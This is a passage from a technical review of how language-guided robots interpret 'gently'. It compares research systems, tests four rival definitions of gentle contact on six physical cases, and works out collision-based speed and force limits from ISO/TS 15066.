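The task was to wipe a whiteboard. Before each demonstration, the operator set each dial to 0, 0.5 or 1 and then tried to match those settings. The team recorded five demonstrations of each of the nine combinations. These included slow, strong wiping and fast, weak wiping, so the robot had examples with one quantity low and the other high, which Tabero leaves out.

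The robot has no force sensor. Software estimates the torque at its joints, and the researchers used the estimates for the two load-bearing joints to measure contact force. In a line fitted to the demonstrations, this torque rises from 0.02 newton metres at the weak setting, where the wiper barely touches the board, to 0.70 at the strong setting.

The robot completed all 45 test runs. Turning the force dial changed the robot's torque 97 per cent as much as in the demonstrations, compared with 90 per cent for an earlier design. The improvement came from feeding the dial settings into every layer of the part of the network that generates movements and removing another input that interfered with them. Either change alone made the robot follow the force dial less well.

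Speed was easier, and all four designs the researchers compared came within about 10 per cent of the demonstrated range. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that a robot can control its speed through its own joint movements, whereas force also depends on the surface it presses against. A robot that slows down when told to be gentle is therefore adjusting the quantity it can control most reliably, even if the person meant force.

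Force and speed have separate settings, but the results don't show that they act independently. For each force setting, the researchers averaged over all three speeds, which would hide any tendency to press harder when moving faster. They mention that force and speed had interfered with each other in the earlier work they built on, and they did not set out to solve that problem.

### A robot that washes arms

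Unlike the systems described so far, which handle objects, the robot tested in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) touches people. Its system, BRIDGE, starts with a planned movement that has a position, a speed and a force at each point. When the person speaks, the robot pauses, and a general-purpose language model (GPT-4.1) returns changes to the plan.

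Changes to speed and force are multipliers. "Go slower" halves the speed by default, but the model can choose a smaller change for "slightly slower" or a larger one for "much slower", down to about a third. Repeated requests compound, so two default reductions leave a quarter of the original value. A person can also ask for a change near one part of the body, and its effect fades with distance. If they ask for half the force at the elbow, the robot uses about 70 per cent of the planned force 7 centimetres away.

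The instructions to the language model don't specify which quantity "gentler" should change. They list "slower", "gentler" and "less force" together as examples of requests for a multiplier below 1. "Slower" refers to speed and "less force" to force, but the model could respond to "gentler" by lowering the force, the speed or both, since it may change more than one quantity per request. Wang and colleagues don't report which it lowered.

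At the system's top speed of 0.1 m/s, the 4 kg robot from the earlier examples would hit a trapped hand with a first peak of about 55 N. Halving the speed would reduce this peak to 27 N. Halving the planned force instead would barely change the first peak, but it would reduce the push that follows.

Multipliers also make "gentler" relative to the existing plan. A default that halves the force reduces a planned 10 N to 5 N and a planned 2 N to 1 N. This suits "gentler", which means only less than before. It is less helpful when someone says "be gentle" before the robot has started, because the result then depends on the force chosen by whoever wrote the plan.

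The instructions treat force and pressure as the same thing. They describe each point of the plan as having a "force (pressure)", and one sample reply is "I'm decreasing the pressure by half". If the washcloth's contact area stays constant, halving the force also halves the pressure. But the system doesn't represent contact area, so it can't, for example, lower the pressure by using a flatter part of the tool.

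### Did people notice the change in force?

Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90 in a retirement community. The robot scratched their arms, fed them applesauce and wiped their forearms with a dry washcloth. Scratching focused on changes in position, feeding on changes in speed and wiping on changes in force. Participants tried BRIDGE and two other versions, one that made the changes without replying and one that listened and paused but changed nothing.

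In the scratching task, participants gave the unresponsive robot very low ratings for success. In the wiping task, three quarters of them rated it 5 or higher out of 7, and its ratings did not differ significantly from BRIDGE's. Some participants said they had felt the force change when it hadn't.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to people's bias toward assuming that their command worked when they can't easily feel the result. Some participants may also have been content with the original force, in which case the task would have succeeded without any change. Either way, the ratings are not evidence that BRIDGE made the wiping feel gentler. The researchers plotted the robot's position for the scratching task and its speed for the feeding task, but they didn't plot forces for the wiping task because there was no target force to compare them with.

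Asking users is an unreliable way to define gentleness, because they can be satisfied even when the robot hasn't changed its force and may not feel a change that was measured.

BRIDGE can also respond with a clarifying question, as it did after 17 per cent of the things participants said. For example, it responds to "This doesn't feel good" with an open question. The researchers instructed the model not to suggest speed, force or position unless the person has clearly mentioned it, because they wanted users to stay in control of what they asked for. As a result, the robot doesn't ask whether "gentler" means moving more slowly or pressing less hard, which would be the most useful question about the word.

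### Grip opening, stiffness and plain newtons

Other systems also leave the choice of values to a general-purpose model. *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary test in which a model received the permitted ranges for a gripper's opening and force. "Hold it lightly" made the model lower the force, and "hold it firmly" made it raise both the force and the opening. Phrases such as "loosen it slightly" produced smaller changes.

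Kato and colleagues give no values for these changes and present the test as a direction for future work. The wider opening for "firmly" is odd, since moving the fingers apart would normally loosen a grip. The model may have adjusted two numbers that seemed related to strength without accounting for their effect on the gripper. The researchers also suggest learning a numerical range for each user's expressions, which would suit "gently" because its meaning varies so much.

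Some systems use language to help set the stiffness of the whole arm, which is how strongly the arm resists being pushed away from its planned position. If a table is 1 centimetre higher than the robot expects, an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m presses on it with 10 N, and one with a stiffness of 200 N/m presses with 2 N.

In *OmniVIC* (2025), a model infers the task's context from images and the instruction, retrieves similar past tasks and then sets a stiffness and a damping value for each of the three directions in space. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) describes a similar system whose model also receives live force readings. Both systems also limit force, since low stiffness alone doesn't guarantee a light touch. An arm with a stiffness of 200 N/m still presses with 10 N if its target position is 5 centimetres below the surface.

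*CompVLA* (2026) describes a model that predicts both a stiffness and a "virtual displacement", the distance beyond the surface at which the target should lie. The product of the two sets the steady force. The robot can therefore press hard while staying springy, or press lightly while holding its position firmly in other directions. This could accommodate a "gentle but firm" touch better than a single force setting, but it wouldn't soften the first impact much.

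*VisForce* (2026) avoids having to interpret words like "gentle" by taking the desired force for each finger in newtons. This makes the command exact, but someone still has to know how many newtons suit each object. The test objects include a tube of toothpaste and an egg.

### Mostly force, and often only grip force

The table compares the systems that researchers tested with words such as "gently", or with a dial for the same purpose.

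| System | What a gentle instruction lowers | Who chose the values | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactile-VLA | Force of inserting a plug | People giving demonstrations | Insertion force, success |
| Bi-LAT | Strength of a grasp | People giving demonstrations | Joint angle and torque |
| Tabero | Grip force | Researchers, through simulator settings | Grip force, push on the object, success |
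| Tacinf | Grip force | Researchers and remote operators | Grip force, success |
| Bi-MoDe | Force on a whiteboard, with speed separate | Operators giving demonstrations | Joint torque, duration, success |
| BRIDGE | Force, speed or both | A language model, with half as the default | Position, speed, users' ratings |
| Kato and colleagues' test | Grip force | A language model, within set ranges | Direction of the change |

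Four of the seven systems treat gentleness as a weaker grip on an object. The other three also include force, but as a push on a plug, a board or a person's arm. BRIDGE is the only one that might respond to "gentler" by slowing down.

Five systems have full experiments on force or speed: Tactile-VLA, Tabero, Tacinf, Bi-MoDe and BRIDGE. None of them has published measurements of pressure or transferred energy. Pressure would have been a natural addition for Tabero and Tacinf, because their fingertip sensors produce images of the contact surface from which researchers could estimate the contact area. A finger pressing with 1.85 N, half of Tabero's gentle grip force, produces a mean pressure of 1.85 N/cm² over 1 cm². On a ridge with an area of 0.05 cm², the same force produces 37 N/cm², which could easily mark a ripe pear.

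The emphasis on grip makes sense for robots that pick up groceries, because squeezing too hard crushes the food, but it works poorly for other kinds of contact. In one of the other tasks that the Tabero team replayed at the 10 per cent setting, the grip averaged 1.1 N but the push on the object peaked at 169 N, and the team's labelling rule still counts this contact as gentle.

A robot laying an open hand on a shoulder doesn't grip anything. Tabero's formula for grip force uses the smaller of the two finger forces, so if only one finger touches the shoulder, the formula gives zero however hard the robot pushes.

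## Rival definitions of gentle contact, tested on cases

A definition of "gentle" that suits groceries but gives no sensible answer for a shoulder is too narrow. Four broader definitions are worth comparing:

1. The single-quantity definition: one of the four quantities, the same one in every situation, is low for that kind of contact.
2. The all-ceilings definition: force, pressure, impact speed and transferred energy all stay below ceilings set for the body part or object.
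3. The situational definition: the situation selects one of the four quantities, and that quantity is low.
4. The effect definition: the contact causes no pain, damage or alarm, and the quantities are only evidence of whether it will.

None of these definitions comes from a standard. The verdicts below are arguments from ordinary usage and simple mechanics rather than empirical findings, and a survey of what people call gentle could overturn some of them.

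### Six awkward contacts

The table gives rough figures for six contacts. A heavy robot arm settles on a person's hand and pins it to a tabletop for ten minutes through a 50 cm² pad. A finger with an effective mass of 50 grams taps a shoulder. A padded palm pushes a frail person who is standing up. A fingertip presses on a closed eyelid. A care robot lifts a 60 kg patient on supports with a total area of 1,000 cm². A gripper picks up a 60-gram egg.

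| Contact | Force | Pressure | Impact speed | Kinetic energy at first touch | Gentle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hand | 100 N | 2 N/cm² | 0.01 m/s | 0.005 J | No |
| Tap on the shoulder | 21 N | 21 N/cm² | 0.5 m/s | 0.006 J | Yes |
| Push on the shoulder | 40 N | 0.4 N/cm² | 0.05 m/s | 0.005 J | No |
| Fingertip on an eyelid | 2 N | 2 N/cm² | 0.005 m/s | 0.00005 J | No |
| Lifting a patient | 590 N | 0.6 N/cm² | 0.02 m/s | 0.004 J | Yes |
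| Weak grip on an egg | 0.8 N | 0.4 N/cm² | 0.01 m/s | under 0.0001 J | No |

The push is rough because it can make a person fall. A rigid 60 kg figure whose centre of mass is 8 cm in front of its heels tips over backwards if pushed at shoulder height with about 36 N. A healthy adult takes a step, but a frail one may fall. A pressure of 2 N/cm² on the eyelid is about ten times the normal pressure inside an eye. The egg needs a grip of about 1.2 N if the friction coefficient is 0.5. At 0.8 N it slips, and after a fall of 80 cm it hits the floor at 4 m/s.

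In every column of numbers, the highest value belongs to a contact that most people would call gentle.

### One quantity for every situation

People can usually say which of two touches is gentler. Ranking touches this way requires a scale, and the simplest scale is a single physical quantity. A controller also needs a specific quantity to reduce. Force is the natural choice because most language-driven systems already reduce it.

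The weak step is inferring a single quantity from an ordering, because combining several scales can also produce an ordering. The table illustrates the problem, but a defender could fairly reply that "low" depends on the comparison class, so 590 N may be low for a lift even though it would be very high for a tap.

That reply doesn't apply to comparisons within one class. Suppose a second robot hauls the same patient up by the armpits, with 300 N over 60 cm², while her legs carry the rest. It uses half the force of the first robot but more than eight times the pressure, and she would surely prefer the first. So force gives the wrong order for lifting. The shoulder tap is gentler than the shoulder push that topples someone, although the tap has higher pressure, speed and energy. Those three quantities therefore give the wrong order for the shoulder contacts, and none of the four ranks both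 pairs correctly.

### Ceilings on all four

The all-ceilings definition rests partly on how people use the word. Phrases such as "gentle except when she pulled off the plaster" suggest that a gentle contact must be acceptable in every respect that counts. The definition also rests on a physical premise, that a contact can do harm through one quantity while the others stay low, as a needle does through pressure and a slow vice through force. A cautious robot should therefore keep all these quantities low.

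It is doubtful that speed itself makes contact harmful. Unless it startles people, speed hurts them only through the force, pressure or energy it produces. A foam ball moving at 8 m/s, for example, does no harm. A speed limit of 0.25 m/s would rule out a tap on the shoulder for no good reason.

Some robots already work under several limits. *Contact Harness* (2026) describes a language-model agent that moves a seven-joint arm at no more than 0.035 m/s, with a "soft force limit" that defaults to 10 N. Meeting one limit doesn't guarantee meeting the other. If the arm had an effective mass of 4 kg and hit a trapped hand at top speed, the first force peak would be about 19 N. The agent can also change the force limit, so the limit's reliability depends on the model's judgement.

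The limits in ISO/TS 15066 don't separate the gentle contacts from the others among the six cases. The pinned hand, the push, the eyelid and the egg all stay within its force and pressure limits for the hand, shoulder or face, though the eggshell has no limit of its own. The lift exceeds the 210 N limit for the back. Stricter limits wouldn't help, because the limit for the back and shoulders would have to be below 36 N to prevent the fall and at least 590 N to permit the lift.

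One reply is to set limits for each task as well as each body part. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) does this with a humanoid robot whose force threshold can be changed while it works. Low thresholds suit hugging, and higher ones allow firmer support when the robot helps someone stand up. For people and fragile objects such as balloons, the threshold ranges from 5 to 15 N. To check the upper value against ISO/TS 15066, the paper assumes a contact area of only 0.25 cm², where 15 N produces 60 N/cm², half the limit for the breastbone. The same pressure exceeds the abdominal limit of 40 N/cm² derived from the Fraunhofer control group's pain threshold.

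Task-specific maximums would fix the lift but not the egg, where the problem is too little force. The egg needs a minimum force as well as a maximum. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) includes such a minimum. Its robot trains with a simulated human partner and earns a reward when the contact force is soft enough to be comfortable but firm enough for the person to feel. It loses reward if the wrong part of its body touches the partner. For objects, Wu and colleagues acknowledge an inherent trade-off between gentleness and reliability at very low forces, and their system doesn't optimise the two together.

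### Letting the situation choose

The situational definition is based on the observation that in most contacts one quantity is much closer to causing harm than the others. With a sharp tool that quantity is pressure, and with a broad pad that traps a hand it is force. If a robot keeps that quantity low, the others hardly matter. The standards already do something similar, because contact area determines whether the pressure limit or the force limit is reached first.

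Defining gentle contact as low pressure works well for lifting a patient, because the robot can keep the pressure low while using as much force as the patient's weight requires. The definition also works for touching an eyelid, provided that "low" means low for an eye.

But one instruction can involve two dangers, as when a robot's hand lands on someone and then keeps pushing. The defender can treat these as separate situations, judging the landing by speed and the push by force. That seems reasonable, and controllers that handle impact and squeeze separately already exist.

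The frail person's balance is harder to account for, because the danger depends on where the push lands, how the person is standing and whether they can take a step, and none of the four quantities includes these factors. Force comes closest, but 40 N is low for a shoulder by any ordinary comparison. The egg is also a problem, because it breaks at a low value of the selected quantity.

The situational definition also needs a rule for choosing a quantity. The obvious one is to choose the quantity most likely to cause pain, damage or alarm. A robot that follows this rule is using the effect definition to decide, so the situational definition describes a method of control more than a meaning of "gentle".

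### Judging by the effect

People who ask for a gentle touch mostly care about how it affects them, and because bodies differ, no set of physical values guarantees the effect they want. The limits in the standards are also based on when pain or injury begins. On this view, a force reading is an imperfect sign of whether contact is gentle, not a definition of gentleness.

Research on handling objects follows the same reasoning. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) describes a robot that pulls one item from a crowded shelf. The robot has two limits on impulse, or force over time, and the researchers chose both measures because they indicate damage. One limit applies to the peak force on the touch sensors, because peak force is most likely to damage an object. The other applies to the net force, because the touch sensors don't cover the whole arm.

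The effect definition gives the right answer in all six cases, but as stated, a nurse who gently changed a dressing would count as rough if it hurt anyway. The definition should instead be that a contact is gentle if it can be expected to cause no more pain, damage or alarm than the task makes unavoidable. Because this depends on expected effects, a robot that swings its arm past someone's face and misses the nose only by luck hasn't been gentle.

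A practical objection is that a robot can't command an effect and can't always observe one. In the arm-washing study, people reported success even when the robot had ignored their request to change the force. The best reply is that a robot should use several kinds of evidence and not fully trust any of them. For example, measured force can reveal a push that the person hasn't noticed, and a wince can reveal a sore spot that the force limit doesn't cover.

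Alarm is the hardest of the three effects to measure. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports that a light arm called ARMADA hit a force gauge with an average of 50.5 N near its top speed, and concludes that it can operate safely even at that speed. The paper compares this with a human palm strike of about 575 N at a similar speed, which works out to roughly 5.4 m/s from the palm figures. An arm moving that fast would frighten almost anyone. The reading is also suspiciously low, because even 100 grams hitting tissue as stiff as a hand at that speed would produce over 400 N. The gauge may have given way or responded too slowly to catch the peak.

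The table shows where each definition goes wrong, using the specification's limits as the ceilings where it has them.

| Contact | Single quantity | All ceilings | Situational | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hand | Fails with pressure, speed or energy | Fails | Works with force | Works |
| Tap on the shoulder | Fails with speed | Fails with a 0.25 m/s cap | Works with force | Works, unless it startles |
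| Push on the shoulder | Fails with pressure, speed or energy | Fails | Fails, as balance is not an option | Works |
| Fingertip on an eyelid | Works only with a limit for eyes | Fails without a limit for eyes | Works with pressure | Works |
| Lifting a patient | Fails with force | Fails | Works with pressure | Works |
| Weak grip on an egg | Fails | Fails | Fails, as it has no minimum | Works |

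The effect definition fits every case tested, but it states only what the robot should achieve and supplies no numbers. An engineer who adopts it still needs force, pressure, speed and energy to specify a gentle movement.

### One command in numbers: "gently move my hand aside"

Suppose a person's hand rests on a table and the robot's arm has an effective mass of 4 kg. With the specification's values for a hand (a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm), the collision model gives these speed limits as the assumptions become stricter.

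| Assumption added | Force allowed at the first peak | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| The hand is free to move | 280 N | 1.4 m/s |
| The table traps the hand | 280 N | 0.51 m/s |
| The robot touches it with a 0.5 cm² edge | 190 N | 0.35 m/s |
| The contact must be tolerable any number of times | 44 N | 0.08 m/s |

The fall from 1.4 to 0.51 m/s comes entirely from trapping the hand, which raises the reduced mass μ from 0.52 to 4 kg. The permitted force is the same in both cases.

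The allowed speed then falls to 0.35 m/s because of the tool's shape and the decision to limit pressure as well as force. The pressure limit for brief contact is 380 N/cm², which works out to 190 N over 0.5 cm². A robot that turned its wrist to make contact with a flat surface could return to 0.51 m/s.

The last and largest reduction comes from a judgement about how mild the contact should be. The 44 N ceiling is from the draft ISO report on machinery, which sets a minimum contact area of 0.8 cm², so someone would have to round off the edge before using that ceiling. Applying the draft's pressure limit to the sharper edge anyway would allow only 28 N and 0.05 m/s.

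Using 280 N as the limit for a trapped hand depends on Svarny and colleagues' interpretation of the specification, in which a blow to a trapped body part counts as transient if the force then dies away. The stricter limit of 140 N would roughly halve the permitted speed for a flat contact. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, use software to lower the arm's apparent mass so that the formula permits higher speeds. A robot shouldn't rely on that allowance when the first force peak arrives within about a hundredth of a second.

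The robot also chooses the direction of approach. If it comes down from above, the table traps the hand. If it comes from the side, the hand can slide, and the 44 N ceiling then allows 0.22 m/s. The specification's force limit for a brief impact permits 1.4 m/s from the side, but that speed wouldn't meet the request, because it would slap the hand and send it across the table at about 1.2 m/s.

After the landing, the robot still has to move the hand. A relaxed hand and forearm might press on the table with 15 N, and with a friction coefficient of 0.4 it takes about 6 N to slide them. A 10 N cap on the push, one fourteenth of the sustained limit, would be enough. If 10 N doesn't move the hand, the person is probably resisting or something is in the way, and the robot shouldn't push harder in either case.

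### What a robot has to find out first

The worked example can be condensed into one formula:

v_max = min(F_max, p_max·A) / √(μ·k)

Each symbol in the formula depends on information the robot needs about the contact. The questions below come from the formula and the six cases, not from a standard. The speeds are for the 4 kg arm and a first peak on a trapped body part, except where the hand is free.

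| Question | What it determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a person or an object? | Which limits apply, and whether there is a minimum force | An egg needs a grip of at least 1.2 N |
| Which body part? | F_max, p_max and k | Face 0.12 m/s, abdomen 1.1 m/s |
| Can it move away? | μ | Free hand 1.4 m/s, trapped hand 0.51 m/s |
| What is the contact area? | A | Flat surface 0.51 m/s, 0.5 cm² edge 0.35 m/s |
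| How long will the contact last? | Whether the brief or sustained limit applies | 280 N at first, 140 N after half a second |
| How often will it happen? | How much discomfort is acceptable | Once a day 0.22 m/s, any number of times 0.08 m/s |

The answers depend heavily on the data behind them. For example, the abdomen's 1.1 m/s would be 0.4 m/s with the pain-based impact limit of 80 N from the Fraunhofer tests.

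A robot can often answer these questions without help. Its cameras can identify a hand and the table beneath it, and its design data give the shape of the surface it will use. Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial installations lack such perception and rely on worst-case assumptions instead. They also find no controllers in the literature that actively manage contact area during an interaction. This gap is unfortunate because turning its hand flat is one of the easiest ways for a robot to be gentler without slowing down.

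Some cases require the robot to avoid contact or change the task, whatever result the formula gives. DGUV rules out contact with the eyes and throat, says any unavoidable clamping should be confined to the arms and hands, and requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free. Those rules are for industrial workplaces, but a home robot has at least as much reason to follow them. The push and egg cases also require checking whether the person could fall or the object could drop, which the formula doesn't cover.

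### When to ask

Cameras can't show a robot that a shoulder is sore under a shirt, or that someone dislikes slow stroking. The person can tell it, but answering questions takes time and people tire of it.

In *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a language model estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot then executes it, asks about it or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected cost. In the main set of costs, a needless question costs 1, executing an ambiguous instruction costs 5 and executing an unsafe one costs 20. These values express preferences, so an operator can change them. With these costs, if an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it only when the probability that it is clear exceeds five sixths.

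Derner tested this on three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On household instructions, the average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two prompting methods and an unguarded agent. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The tests involved only decisions about text, and no robot moved. The ambiguous household instructions were unclear about which object the person meant, not how to touch it.

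The principle still applies to "gently". A question is worth asking if it reduces the expected loss from a mistake by more than the loss from asking. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the robot has misread the word, the answer would settle its meaning, and asking counts as a loss of 1. If a mistake means a slightly unpleasant wipe, a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.6 and the question isn't worth asking. If it means pressing on a fresh wound, a loss of 10, the expected loss is 3 and the robot should ask.

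Often the robot can satisfy every plausible meaning of "gentle". To move the hand aside, it can arrive slowly and push lightly, so it doesn't need to ask whether the person meant speed or force. Asking is useful when the robot can't satisfy both, for example when a cloth needs a certain force to clean the skin and the robot can move more slowly but not press more lightly.

The wording of a robot's questions matters too. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, argue that questions which are hard to answer lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and so to more questions. Their robot is trying to identify an object, but the point applies even more to touch, since hardly anyone could say how many newtons they would like. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) instructs its language model to present the available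 options clearly, while BRIDGE, the arm-washing system, asks open questions. A question like "Slower, or lighter?" would be easy to answer, but it might lead someone to choose one of those options when their real complaint was that the cloth felt cold.

There is little direct evidence about manner words, and the BRIDGE study comes closest to providing it. Wang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that made the same kinds of changes but never spoke. All 18 participants preferred the one that talked. They found it more interactive, were more confident that it had understood them, and could tell more easily what had changed. Their ratings of task success and control did not differ significantly between the two. Because the talking version both asked questions and confirmed each change aloud, we can't tell from the ratings how much each helped. In interviews, participants were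 uniformly positive about the questions but divided over the confirmations, which one participant thought could become annoying.

The same study suggests an alternative to asking in advance. Participants tended to watch the robot first and then correct it often when it was 15 to 30 per cent of the way through the task. A robot that wipes an arm can therefore begin lightly, say what it is doing and let the person ask for more, because a wipe that is too light does almost no harm. But a robot that lifts a patient has to settle how firmly to hold her before her weight leaves the bed, because it can drop her if its hold starts out too weak.
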